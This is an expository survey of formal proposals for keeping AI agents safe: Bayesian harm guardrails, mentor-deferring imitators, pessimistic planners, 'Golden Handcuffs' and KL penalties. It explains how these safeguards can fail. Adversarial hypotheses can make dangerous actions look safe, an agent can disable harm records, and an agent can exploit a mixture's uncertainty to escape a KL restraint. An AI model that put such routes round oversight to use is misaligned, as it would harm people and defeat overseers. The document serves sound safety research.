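BoMAI plans with one world-model, so it takes a danger into account only if that model predicts it. Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious use of the posterior in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. An agent of any kind suggests an action, and a separate *guardrail* computes the chance of harm under each of the leading hypotheses. The guardrail rejects the action if any of these chances is above a threshold C. Harm can be any yes-or-no event to which every hypothesis assigns a probability. The guardrail checks each action as the agent suggests it, because nobody can test an AI system in every possible situation beforehand.

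### A committee with one correct member

The paper introduces the idea with a committee of wise people. Each member has a different theory of the world, and all the theories fit the data equally well. One is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of harm amounts to a vote with equal weights. That works if most members agree with the correct one, but otherwise they can outvote the one who is right.

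Suppose a committee has ten members. The correct one puts the chance of harm at 90% and the other nine put it at 1%. The average is 9.9%, so a committee that accepts risks of up to 10% goes ahead. If it uses the highest estimate, 90%, it refuses. The highest estimate can't be lower than the true chance, whichever member is correct.

In practice, some hypotheses are more plausible than others, and a large class contains some hypothesis that predicts disaster from any action. A guardrail that checked every action against the whole class would reject them all, so it has to leave out implausible hypotheses without leaving out the true one.

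With i.i.d. data, a simple guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's posterior weight by the chance of harm it gives, then uses the chance of harm from the hypothesis with the largest product. From some finite time onward, the true hypothesis has the highest weight. Another hypothesis can then match its product only by giving a higher chance of harm, so the estimate is never too low. Before that time, the estimate can be too low. For example, if the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.1 and gives a 90% chance of harm, its product is 0.09. A rival with a weight of 0.9 and an 11% chance of harm has a product of 0.099, so the guardrail uses 11%.

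### Why the truth keeps some weight

An agent's observations are not i.i.d., and the posterior may never settle on the truth. The paper shows that the truth's weight is nevertheless unlikely to fall very far. The proof follows the inverse of that weight:

W = 1 / (posterior weight of the truth)

When an observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the truth's weight by μ(z)/M(z), where μ(z) is the probability the truth gave to z and M(z) is the probability the mixture gave to it. So W is multiplied by M(z)/μ(z). The observation comes from the true process, so z occurs with probability μ(z), and this factor cancels in the average:

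expected new W = sum over z of μ(z) · W · M(z)/μ(z) = W · (sum over z of M(z)) ≤ W

The sum covers only observations that are possible under the truth, so the mixture's probabilities for them add up to at most 1. Therefore, W never rises on average.

For example, suppose the truth is a fair coin, its only rival gives heads a 90% chance, and each has half the weight, so W is 2. After heads, the truth's weight falls to 0.357 and W rises to 2.8. After tails, its weight rises to 0.833 and W falls to 1.2. The average of 2.8 and 1.2 is 2, the value before the toss.

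Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if a quantity such as W is never negative and never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. The paper compares W to a share price that isn't expected to rise. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value, an investor could buy at the start, sell at that level, and expect a profit.

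W starts at 1/w, where w is the truth's prior weight. Setting λ = 1/(δw) gives the main result:

with probability at least 1 − δ, the truth's posterior weight never falls below δ · w

This bound holds at all future times at once, whatever the rival hypotheses, even adversarial ones. If w is 2⁻²⁰ and δ is 0.01, there is a 99% chance that the truth's share of the weight will never fall below about one hundred-millionth.

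A simple case shows that the bound can't be much tighter. Suppose the true model assigns probability δ to a particular first observation, a rival model assigns it probability 1, and the two agree about everything afterwards. That observation occurs with probability δ. When it does, the true model's weight, if it was small to begin with, falls to about δ times its starting value, and no later evidence restores it.

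### The top set

To use this result, the guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps a *top set*. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. Suppose there are four hypotheses, with weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The second has 37.5% of the combined weight of the first two (0.3/0.8), the third has about 16% of the combined weight of the first three, and the fourth has 5% of the total. With α = 0.2 the set contains the top two hypotheses, and with α = 0.1 it contains the top three.

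At α = 1, only the MAP model is left, because a second hypothesis would have to weigh as much as itself and the MAP model combined, which is impossible. The guardrail then applies the single-model rule to harm. A smaller α admits more hypotheses.

All the weights together add up to 1, so any hypothesis with a weight of at least α is in the set. If α is less than δw, the truth therefore stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does:

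true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm given by any hypothesis in the top set

With probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never accepts an action whose true chance of harm is above C. The limit applies to each action separately, so an agent that takes many actions can still accumulate a large total risk.

### What the guarantee costs

For w = 2⁻²⁰ and δ = 0.01, α has to be below about 9.5 × 10⁻⁹. The n-th ranked hypothesis has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the top n, because each hypothesis above it weighs at least as much. It can therefore be in the set only if n is at most 1/α, about 105 million here. The set reaches that size when very many hypotheses have nearly equal weights, as they may early in learning. The guardrail would then have to work out the consequences of every suggested action under about a hundred million hypotheses.

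Twenty bits is also a very short description of a world. If the true hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe, the limit on the size of the set is about 10³². The number of hypotheses that the guardrail may have to check grows in proportion to 1/w, as the single-model rule's error bound did.

The set shrinks slowly as data arrives. If the true coin is fair and a rival model that gives heads a 60% chance starts with the same weight as the true model, the rival takes about 900 tosses on average to leave the set. An agent that used only the most probable model would usually have stopped using the rival long before then.

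The designer also has to choose α without knowing w, since knowing w would require knowing how complex the truth is. If the designer allows for 20 bits and the truth takes 25, the possible failure rate is 32% instead of 1%, and at 27 bits there is no guarantee.

The mixture has a guarantee of the same kind, but it is too weak to be useful. The true model has a weight of at least δw, so the true chance of harm is at most the mixture's estimate divided by δw. To be 99% sure that the true chance is never above 1%, a guardrail using the mixture would have to reject any action with an estimated risk above about one in ten billion. The paper gives a tighter bound, based on the largest single product of weight and harm, but this bound can also be far above 1, in which case it rules nothing out. However, according to the paper, the top set is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone.

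### The exploding slot machines

The researchers tested several guardrails in a simulated game that is small enough for exact Bayesian calculations. The agent has up to 25 turns, and on each turn it chooses one of ten slot machine arms. It can see which of ten possible features each arm has, but not which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that pay, and individual rewards vary randomly around that average with a standard deviation of 1. There are 1,024 possible sets of paying features, and the agent starts by giving them equal weight.

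If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends in a "death". The limit is about 4.1, the average reward of the best arm in a typical game. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicts with its safety. It can choose only arms that the guardrail accepts, and the episode also ends if it accepts none.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail at several thresholds C:

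| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true hidden list | Near zero at low thresholds, frequent at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the mixture |
| Mixture | Zero at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true list |
| Top set, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher at first, but starts to fall at C = 0.1 because of early deaths |
| Top set, middling α | Similar to the mixture, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Similar to the mixture, sometimes less and sometimes more |
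| Top set, α near 0 | Few | Low |
| Largest product of weight and harm | Few | Low |

The guardrail with α near 1 is close to the single-model rule, and it does badly because it relies on one hypothesis before the evidence favors any. On the first turn all 1,024 hypotheses are tied, so at α = 1 the guardrail picks one arbitrarily. For an arm with four features, 69% of the time it picks a hypothesis under which two or fewer of them add reward. The chance of an explosion is then below 2%, and the guardrail accepts the arm at C = 0.1. Under the mixture the chance is about 7%, so the arm is also accepted. A guardrail that uses every hypothesis rejects the arm, because the chance is 45% under the hypothesis that all ten features add reward. That is why a very small α leads to few deaths and little reward.

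At C = 0.1, the agent often dies even under the guardrail that uses the true model, because the threshold applies to each action separately. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of death, has a 93% chance of dying.

The experiment also measured how often the top set overestimates harm. The theorem guarantees this in at least 1 − α/w of cases, so it guarantees nothing once α exceeds 1/1,024. For large α, the measured rate was far above the guaranteed one. But for arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The good overall rate came from less dangerous arms, for which an underestimate matters less. An engineer who measured only the overall rate would therefore think the method safer than it is.

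A 99% guarantee in this game requires α to be below about 0.00001, and the top set then starts with all 1,024 hypotheses. The theorem doesn't cover the practical settings, where the agent earns a reasonable reward. In those settings, the top set did no better than the mixture overall.

### One false alarm is enough

The theorem limits how often the guardrail accepts dangerous actions, but not how often it rejects safe ones. Some hypotheses fit all the data but predict harm from a harmless action that the agent has never tried. These hypotheses lose no weight while the guardrail keeps rejecting that action.

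With α at 9.5 × 10⁻⁹, such a hypothesis stays in the top set if its description is up to 26 bits longer than the truth's, even when the truth has nearly all the weight. Twenty-six bits encode only about three letters of text, but they allow a great many possible false alarms. The mixture is much less sensitive to them. A false alarm 10 bits longer than the truth that predicts certain harm adds only about 0.1% to the mixture's estimate. The paper lists overcaution as an open problem and suggests that a mentor could demonstrate which actions are harmless.

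The same weakness lets an adversarial hypothesis block actions. A hypothesis with a tiny posterior weight has to predict an enormous loss to influence a planner that uses the mixture, but to make the guardrail reject an action it only has to be in the top set and put the chance of harm above C. It can't get a dangerous action accepted, because every hypothesis in the set, including the truth, has to put the chance of harm at C or below. In this respect the guardrail is safer than the mixture or the single-model rule, provided that refusing to act is safe. If the suggested action is to close a valve during a flood, a false alarm could be disastrous.

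### If the truth drops out

If the truth leaves the top set, the remaining hypotheses could all be adversarial and could all classify a dangerous action as safe, in which case the guardrail would accept it. If the truth is in the class and α is small enough, the chance that the truth ever leaves the top set is at most δ. As before, the odds of adversarial hypotheses against the truth don't improve just because time passes.

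This protection is lost if no hypothesis is exactly true. Suppose a harmless hypothesis predicts the weather well and traffic poorly, an adversarial one does the opposite, and they start with equal weights. During a period of unusual traffic, the adversarial hypothesis gives each day's events a probability of 0.9 and the harmless one gives them 0.5. After 32 such days, the harmless hypothesis has less than 9.5 × 10⁻⁹ of the weight and leaves the set. It might have regained its weight in the next month of unusual weather, but the adversary can act before then. A rich class should also contain a harmless hypothesis that predicts traffic well, and the guardrail is safe if that one stays in the set, but a practical search could easily miss it.

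*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the bound, argues that the guarantee is circular because it assumes the class contains a true hypothesis. To check this, an engineer would have to verify that the system can model the world correctly in every respect relevant to harm, which is most of what the guarantee was supposed to provide.

The criticism seems right for any class of hypotheses that a computer can handle. As a general claim it is a little too strong, because an engineer can include the true hypothesis without knowing which one it is. If the world is computable, the class of all computable hypotheses contains the truth. But no computer can search that class, and the true hypothesis for a realistic world would have so little prior weight in it that α would have to be extremely small.

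If the data are i.i.d. and the class doesn't contain the truth, the paper's argument still applies to the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence. This doesn't help if those hypotheses are wrong about harm, as the rain model was in the chemical tank example. The leak model, which gave the correct probability of a leak, would drop out of a top set with α = 9.5 × 10⁻⁹ after about 250 days on average.

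### Harm that nobody records

A guardrail also needs data about harm, and the records can be wrong. Consider two hypotheses that agree about everything else:

- **True harm:** the harm variable is 1 when harm has occurred.
- **Recorded harm:** the harm variable is 1 when the system has recorded harm.

As with BoMAI's operator and memory hypotheses, no amount of honest data can separate the two while the recording works.

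Suppose the recorded-harm hypothesis has 1,000 times as much weight as the true-harm hypothesis, and the agent proposes an action that would cause an accident and disable the alarm. Under the single-model rule, the estimated chance of harm is zero. The mixture's estimate is about 0.1%, which is too low to stop the action at a threshold of 1%. A top set with a small α contains both hypotheses, so its highest estimate is 100% and the guardrail rejects the action. If tampering with the records also counts as harm under the true-harm hypothesis, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper, whenever it happens.

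The check has to succeed the first time, because data from an unrecorded accident matches the recorded-harm hypothesis and counts against the true-harm hypothesis. If the true-harm hypothesis gave only a 0.1% probability to the alarm staying silent after an accident, each silent accident cuts its odds by a factor of about 1,000. In this example, two unrecorded accidents would remove it from a top set with α = 9.5 × 10⁻⁹. The retention theorem doesn't prevent this, because it assumes the data comes from the true hypothesis, and data from a broken record doesn't.

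### Getting the posterior in the first place

All of these guardrails require a posterior over world-models and an estimate of harm from each, which no existing system provides for the real world. In a post introducing *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, co-author Matt MacDermott agreed that this is the hard part. He thinks solving it would probably require progress on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer.

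The plan is to train neural networks to estimate the posterior. As Bengio explained in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* in August 2024, such estimates can approach the exact posterior with more computation, even without more data. More powerful computers could then make the guardrail safer, whereas in most accounts of AI catastrophe they increase the danger. But a network's estimates will contain errors, and the agent that suggests actions might learn to find errors that let harmful actions through. It is also difficult to search for the most cautious plausible hypothesis each time the agent acts. Bengio suggests that the guardrail might manage with partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong before they make a dangerous decision.

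### The Scientist AI predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the plan for approximating the posterior. In its Scientist AI design, the Predictor receives a statement and some context, and outputs a probability that the statement is true. The training data separates facts from claims. If an engineer says a bridge is safe, the data records only that the engineer said so, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the bridge is safe. The aim is for the Predictor to explain what people say without learning to imitate their goals or deceptions.

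The training objective reaches its minimum only when every answer matches the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so Bengio and colleagues call it "disinterested". For harder questions, a second network, the Explainer, proposes statements that may be relevant. The Predictor estimates how likely these are to be true, and the system averages over several sets of them. The target is therefore the full mixture of models rather than the most probable one.

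The new guardrail also uses one averaged estimate of harm instead of the highest estimate in a top set. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a fixed threshold. A threshold of 0.7 allows the risk to rise from 1% to just under 2%. Suppose a hypothesis with 0.1% of the posterior predicts that releasing the answer will certainly cause harm, while the others put the chance at 1% whether or not it is released. The average rises only to about 1.1%, so the guardrail releases the answer. The earlier guardrail would block it if α were below 0.001, because the top set would then include the hypothesis that predicts harm. The new design is easier to compute and less prone to false alarms, but the other hypotheses can again outweigh the one that is correct.

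The main theorem concerns a different danger, which is that training might produce a Predictor that systematically underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors into bands with similar scores on the training objective, and prove that at every stage of training:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ R × C_bad

R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C_bad is the most that training can multiply that fraction within a band. The proof adds up the risk over the bands, and its value depends mainly on whether R and C_bad are small. The paper doesn't measure either number. It argues that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors, and that C_bad is small because nothing in the training signal favours those errors.

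One of the paper's examples is a mental health chatbot that harms 100 users by sending each of them 100 wrongly approved replies. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. The paper offers this only as an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, the fraction could be much larger, because a single blind spot about one kind of manipulation could cause all 10,000 errors. Red-teaming could show that R is too large, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prove R is small.

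The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, not the true probability of harm. If the data is too limited to reveal a hazard, even a Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will miss it. The accuracy argument still depends on the class containing a correct model. The class consists of causal models written in ordinary language, mathematics and code of any length.

The malign prior argument may apply here too, because the prior favours short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being malicious itself. They argue that if such a model came to dominate, people could discover it by asking the Predictor for its explanations, and the model would raise the estimate of harm because it would predict the harm the agent intends. This is a good answer when the malicious agent is part of the world that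 the hypothesis describes. In Christiano's argument, however, the adversary controls the hypothesis's predictions and can make a dangerous action look safe. Such a hypothesis would lower the averaged estimate of harm, and a Predictor trained to match the posterior would reproduce the error.

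## Deferring to a human when the models leave doubt

A guardrail that rejects every doubtful action can leave an agent unable to act. The agent can instead hand doubtful decisions to a trusted mentor, as BoMAI sometimes does. The designer then has to decide what counts as doubt, and the mentor has to answer the agent's questions. Several designs come with proofs about both, but some are far more demanding than others.

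### Doing only what every leading model allows

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that learns to act as its mentor would. Each of its hypotheses is about the mentor rather than the world, and gives the probability that the mentor would choose each action, given everything that has happened so far. At every step the agent forms a top set, using a threshold α as the guardrail does. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives it. If the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks the mentor to choose.

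Suppose a driving agent has two hypotheses in its top set:

| | Brake | Steer | Speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Hypothesis B | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| What the agent does on its own | 50% | 30% | 0% |

The last row adds up to 80%, so the agent asks 20% of the time. An agent that imitated the equal-weight average of A and B would speed up 10% of the time, even if A is true and the mentor would never do it.

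If A is true, the car steers with a probability of 30% + 20% × 30% = 36%, which is 1.2 times the mentor's own 30%. More generally, as long as the true hypothesis is in the top set:

chance of an action ≤ (1 + chance of asking) × (chance that the mentor would choose it)

These factors multiply over time. If the chances of asking never add up to more than 5 over the agent's whole life, no event becomes more than e⁵ (about 148) times as likely as it would be with the mentor in charge. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance under the mentor would then have at most a one-in-6,700 chance. An event the mentor would never cause keeps a probability of zero.

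Earlier theory on imitation assumed that the environment restarts, as if a driving agent got a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption, but they do assume that the world responds to an action in the same way whether the agent or the mentor chose it. Vanessa Kosoy objected that a person taking an action and an AI taking it are physically different events, and that an adversarial hypothesis might exploit the difference.

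### How often the imitator asks

The agent's chance of asking falls toward zero, and Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on the sum of its cubes:

expected sum of (chance of asking)³ ≤ (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

Here w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis about the mentor. The true hypothesis stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α must be well below w, and the bound grows as 1/w⁴. With two actions, w = 1/1,024 and 99% confidence, the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁹. Since no cubed probability exceeds 1, the theorem does not restrict the agent before that many steps.

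The agent can ask many questions even if the sum of cubes is finite. If the chance of asking at step t were t^(−0.4), for example, that sum would be finite, but the agent would still ask roughly 6,600 times in the first million steps. The theorem therefore doesn't put a fixed limit on the sum of the chances themselves, which can grow in proportion to t^(2/3). This makes the formal guarantee about rare events much weaker than the 148-fold example. It ensures only that as an event's probability under the mentor goes to zero, its probability under the agent does too, possibly far more slowly.

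A toy simulation did much better than the theorem requires. The mentor works at a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation is a set of four yes-or-no features. The agent starts with 531,441 hypotheses about how the mentor chooses, and a client quits after seeing strong evidence that the recommendations follow the wrong pattern. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the agent asked the mentor about 487 times per run, or roughly 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation, and no client quit. With equal prior weights, the theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

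The agent was very cautious in these runs, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. After 1,000 steps of one run, the leading hypotheses assigned one recommendation probabilities between 11% and 44%. The agent used 11%, although the hypothesis that gave this figure had about one four-millionth of the weight of the most heavily weighted hypothesis.

Cohen and colleagues suspect that better bounds exist, and suggest having the mentor make the first N decisions so that the true model starts with more weight. They say the main weaknesses are the choice of α, which requires an estimate of w, and the assumption that the class contains an exact model of the mentor. A model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. But modelling a mentor avoids one difficulty of modelling the whole world, because the computer that runs the agent can be bigger than the mentor.

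### Christiano's hard case

Some dependence on 1/w is unavoidable. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the imitation learner, Paul Christiano described a case in which any safe agent has to ask roughly 1/w questions.

There are N equally weighted hypotheses about the mentor, and only one is true. The agent faces N decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. On one of them, decision k, all the false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different false hypothesis disagrees with all the rest. The agent doesn't know k.

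With N = 1,000, the agent starts with 999 hypotheses on one side and one on the other. The one that differs from the rest is false on every day except day k. Each answer on an ordinary day removes one false hypothesis, so the majority shrinks, but the agent still sees one hypothesis that differs each day and can't tell whether it is day k. It therefore has to ask every time until day k, which may be the last day. A majority vote would make only one mistake over the whole period, the catastrophic one on day k.

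Christiano thought the prior weight w of a correct model of a human was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, which would make a bound of 1/w hopelessly large. Cohen agreed that no algorithm can do better in this case and said his own bound was worse. But he argued, as he had about the single-model rule, that ordinary data would rule out most false hypotheses in large groups. The bound would then depend on how much weight the adversarial hypotheses have compared with the truth, not on the truth's prior weight.

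### Kosoy's rule for deciding when to ask

Kosoy turned this idea into an algorithm. It covers the case where the mentor chooses between two actions, 0 and 1, and every hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. The designer needs two numbers: ε, an upper limit on the total prior weight of the adversarial hypotheses, and δ, a lower limit on the prior weight of the truth. The agent discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ, and then at each step it does the following:

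1. Add up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and of those that predict 1.
2. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if all the survivors agree, take the action that the larger total supports.
3. Otherwise ask the mentor, and eliminate every hypothesis that predicted wrongly.

Take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001. If the totals are 0.55 for action 0 and 0.40 for action 1, the agent takes action 0 without asking the human. The adversaries hold at most 0.1, so they can't account for a lead of 0.15, and the other hypotheses must favour action 0 too. If the totals are 0.50 and 0.45, the adversaries could have produced the lead of 0.05, so the agent asks the human.

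The agent asks only when the totals are close, so at first each answer removes nearly half of the surviving weight. After about log₂(1/ε), or 3, questions, the survivors' total weight is down to roughly ε. From then on an answer may remove just one hypothesis, but each has a weight of at least δ, so there is room for only about ε/δ = 100 of them. Leaving out constant factors, the number of questions is:

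log(1/ε) + ε/δ

This gives about 100 questions in the example. Christiano's hard case could require 1,000 with the same δ, because the adversaries there have nearly all the weight and ε is close to 1.

Christiano accepted that this settles the number of questions for deterministic mentors. For mentors who choose partly at random, he expected the number to be something like ε²/δ², or 10,000 in the example, because adversaries could then shift probabilities slightly instead of making outright errors. Cohen warned that moving from certainty to probabilities might cause problems, since probabilities that shrink toward zero can still add up to infinity.

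The algorithm also assumes that a vote among non-adversarial hypotheses is safe. Kosoy had pointed out earlier in the discussion that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if a harmless hypothesis recommended each one, when the actions come from different plans. The algorithm's other assumption is that asking a human is always safe. Christiano worried about many AI systems stopping to wait for people at the same moment.

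### Is the adversaries' advantage small enough?

Whether Kosoy's rule is practical depends on the ratio ε/δ, and the participants' estimates of it differed by many orders of magnitude. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If a model of a human takes a trillion bits to describe, an adversarial model needs to be only 100 bits shorter to reach that ratio, a difference of one part in ten billion. He thought a smaller difference between the lengths of the shortest honest and adversarial models would be surprising.

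As in their earlier debate, Cohen thought that the honest model was probably the shorter one. He added that a single adversary's weight doesn't matter much, because one question is enough to expose its error even if it has n times as much weight as the truth. Only many separate adversaries can force many questions. Christiano answered that there would be many. If one adversarial program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, padding it with useless bits gives about 2¹⁰⁰ variants that are also shorter.

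They also disagreed about whether so many adversaries would make the agent use up its questions. Christiano argued that if the designer allows a billion questions and there are a billion competent adversaries, the agent loses at least as much as an adversary could gain at the billionth-best moment to betray it, because otherwise some adversary has missed a better opportunity. Cohen replied that the adversaries choose first and the agent asks whenever one of them departs from the truth. An adversary that acts while the truth is still in the top set only triggers a question and eliminates itself, so none has a reason to go first.

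Kosoy at first argued that a high ratio would mean we are almost certainly living in a simulation, in which case AI risk would be the least of our problems, but she later withdrew this argument. She then proposed changing the prior so that it penalizes a hypothesis for the length of its physical laws but not, up to a generous limit, for the length of its description of where the agent's data comes from. Adversaries would then lose the advantage of having a location that is easy to describe. Christiano found this "kind of" scary, because any remaining flaw in the prior might be open to attack. Kosoy expected most flaws to be harmless, since adversaries from universes that a flaw favours would tend to share the flaw and so direct their efforts at the wrong targets.

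Even a moderate ratio could require a lot of computing time. Christiano pointed out that efficient learning algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time, while Kosoy's rule might have to run about ε/δ of them. With the numbers in the example, each prediction would take about 100 times as much computing time.

### Planning for the worst of the leading models

An imitator can't be expected to achieve much more than its mentor. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that pursues reward itself and uses a mentor for exploration. It takes its most probable world-models in order until they cover more than a fraction β of the posterior, and chooses the plan whose reward is highest in the worst of these worlds:

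chosen plan = the plan that maximises [ lowest expected reward under any model in the set ]

In the earlier example of a machine with an untried setting, this agent values a one-day trial at 970 and the old setting at 1,000, as long as the set includes the pessimistic hypothesis. It therefore never runs the trial itself. If the mentor runs it and the new setting works, the agent drops the pessimistic hypothesis and switches to the new setting.

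To decide whether to ask the mentor to act, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. It asks if this figure is larger than its own worst-case value plus a random positive number. For example, if the mentor's figure is 0.9, the agent's is 0.6, and the random number is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the agent asks with a probability of 15%. It also asks whenever its worst-case value is zero.

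Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the chance of the agent asking the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half of the time. They give no bound on how long any of this takes.

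The safety result concerns events that have never happened. Let E be any event that a program can recognise within the limits on time and memory that the designer sets for world-models. Alongside the true model, the class then contains a companion that makes the same predictions until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. While E hasn't happened, no data can separate the two, so the companion keeps a fixed fraction c of the truth's weight. If the companion is in the agent's set, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause E is at least:

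1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the true model's prior weight. The companion works like the hell hypothesis in the "dogmatic" prior, but here the designer uses the threat on purpose, and the mentor provides a way out.

The designer doesn't have to define or record harm, a requirement that was a weak point of the guardrail. The agent avoids every unprecedented event that is simple enough, including catastrophes nobody thought of. But it has to consider a huge number of world-models. If w is 2⁻²⁰ and c is 2⁻³⁰, a 99% guarantee requires the set of models to cover all but about 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the posterior.

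### Golden handcuffs

The 2026 design by Ebtekar and Cohen gets a similar result without a top set. The agent plans with the full mixture. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses also allow a reward of −L, where L is a large number. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying something new, which is why they call the design "Golden Handcuffs".

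The mixture's sensitivity to large predicted losses, which lets small groups of adversaries influence it, is what makes the agent cautious here. If the mixture gives a probability p to a loss of L at every step from now on, the agent's expected value (scaled so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1) is at most:

1 − (L + 1) · p

The agent hands the next step to a mentor when its predicted value is −1 or lower. This happens once the probability p reaches 2/(L + 1), which is about 0.2% for L = 1,000.

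New events raise p because the prior contains every computable hypothesis. Each hypothesis has a companion that runs a second program on the history. The companion makes the same predictions as the original until that program stops, then gives −L forever. If a short program can detect the event E, the companions that stop at E hold a substantial fixed share of the posterior until E happens, and then they all predict disaster. The agent can foresee this, so it doesn't choose an action that would cause E. If a mentor causes E and the rewards stay good, the data refute those companions and the agent becomes less pessimistic about E.

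Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the agent never causes E before a mentor does. The constant C is the same for all events, but it depends on the universal computer. With a larger L, the agent needs more than one precedent. If L is a thousand times this threshold, the mentors have to cause E at least 36 times before the agent will.

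Unlike the 2020 result, this condition doesn't involve the true model's prior weight. Every hypothesis in the mixture has its own companions, so their share doesn't shrink when the truth has little weight. The expected number of steps on which low predicted value makes the agent defer is also only logarithmic in 1/w:

expected number of safety deferrals ≤ L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, L = 1,000 and a true model of 100 bits, the limit is about 7 million steps. But L = 1,000 covers only events whose description length plus C is less than 10 bits. For an event with a 30-bit description, L must be at least a billion even if C is zero, which raises the limit to about 7 trillion steps.

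The agent also has to learn from its mentors, so it lets one take over at random times. It starts such a period at step t with probability t^(−1/3), and the periods slowly get longer. For γ = 0.99, the proof allows these periods to take up about half of the first billion steps, but no more than 7% of the first trillion. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the number of steps, among the first T, at which the agent's prospects are noticeably worse than its best mentor's grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + e), for any positive e. Roughly, a thousand times as many steps bring at most about a hundred times as many such shortfalls. The 2020 agent has no comparable rate, and its theorem covers only one mentor. More caution slows learning, because one term in the new bound grows as L³.

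No computer can run the agent, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that only experiments can show whether some value of L gives a useful balance between safety and performance. The agent treats good novelties like bad ones. If a simple program can recognise a cure for some disease and no mentor can produce one, a large enough L stops the agent from producing it too. The mentors must also stay safe in whatever situation the agent's earlier actions have led to when they take over. The agent might also build a successor without its safeguards, and a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop it.

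### Why staying close to an average imitator may not be enough

Developers often restrain a language model in a simpler way. They start with a *base model* trained to predict human text, and use reinforcement learning to increase some reward. To stop the model from drifting into strange behaviour, they penalise its KL divergence from the base model, averaged over the model's own actions.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that penalizing an agent for departing from a base model can fail to restrain it when the base model is a Bayesian mixture of hypotheses about a trusted person. Suppose the person would never press a certain button, but the mixture gives pressing it a 1% chance. An agent that always presses the button incurs a penalty of ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6, whereas the penalty measured against the real person would be infinite.

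The mixture's predictions are least certain in unfamiliar situations, and the theorem shows how an agent can exploit this. Every hypothesis about the person has a companion that predicts the same behaviour until some new event E, and after that predicts that the person will do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Programs for maximising reward can be short, so the companion may need only a few extra bits, a number written as Δ. Until E happens, the data can't separate a hypothesis from its companion, so the companions keep at least 2^(−Δ) as much weight as the originals. Once E happens, the agent can pursue the reward by almost any means, and its total penalty is at most Δ bits, however long it then acts. If Δ is 50, the limit is about 35 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms).

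Additional hypotheses make a pessimistic agent more cautious, but they give an agent that stays close to a mixture more freedom to act. The pessimistic agent avoids an action if one leading hypothesis predicts disaster, while the other agent can take an action if a small part of the mixture gives it some probability.

More training data helps little. It makes new events harder to describe, which increases Δ, but the description length of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. They also show that replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would be worse, because the agent would then add probability only to actions that maximise reward, even if the base model were a perfect copy of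 the trusted person.

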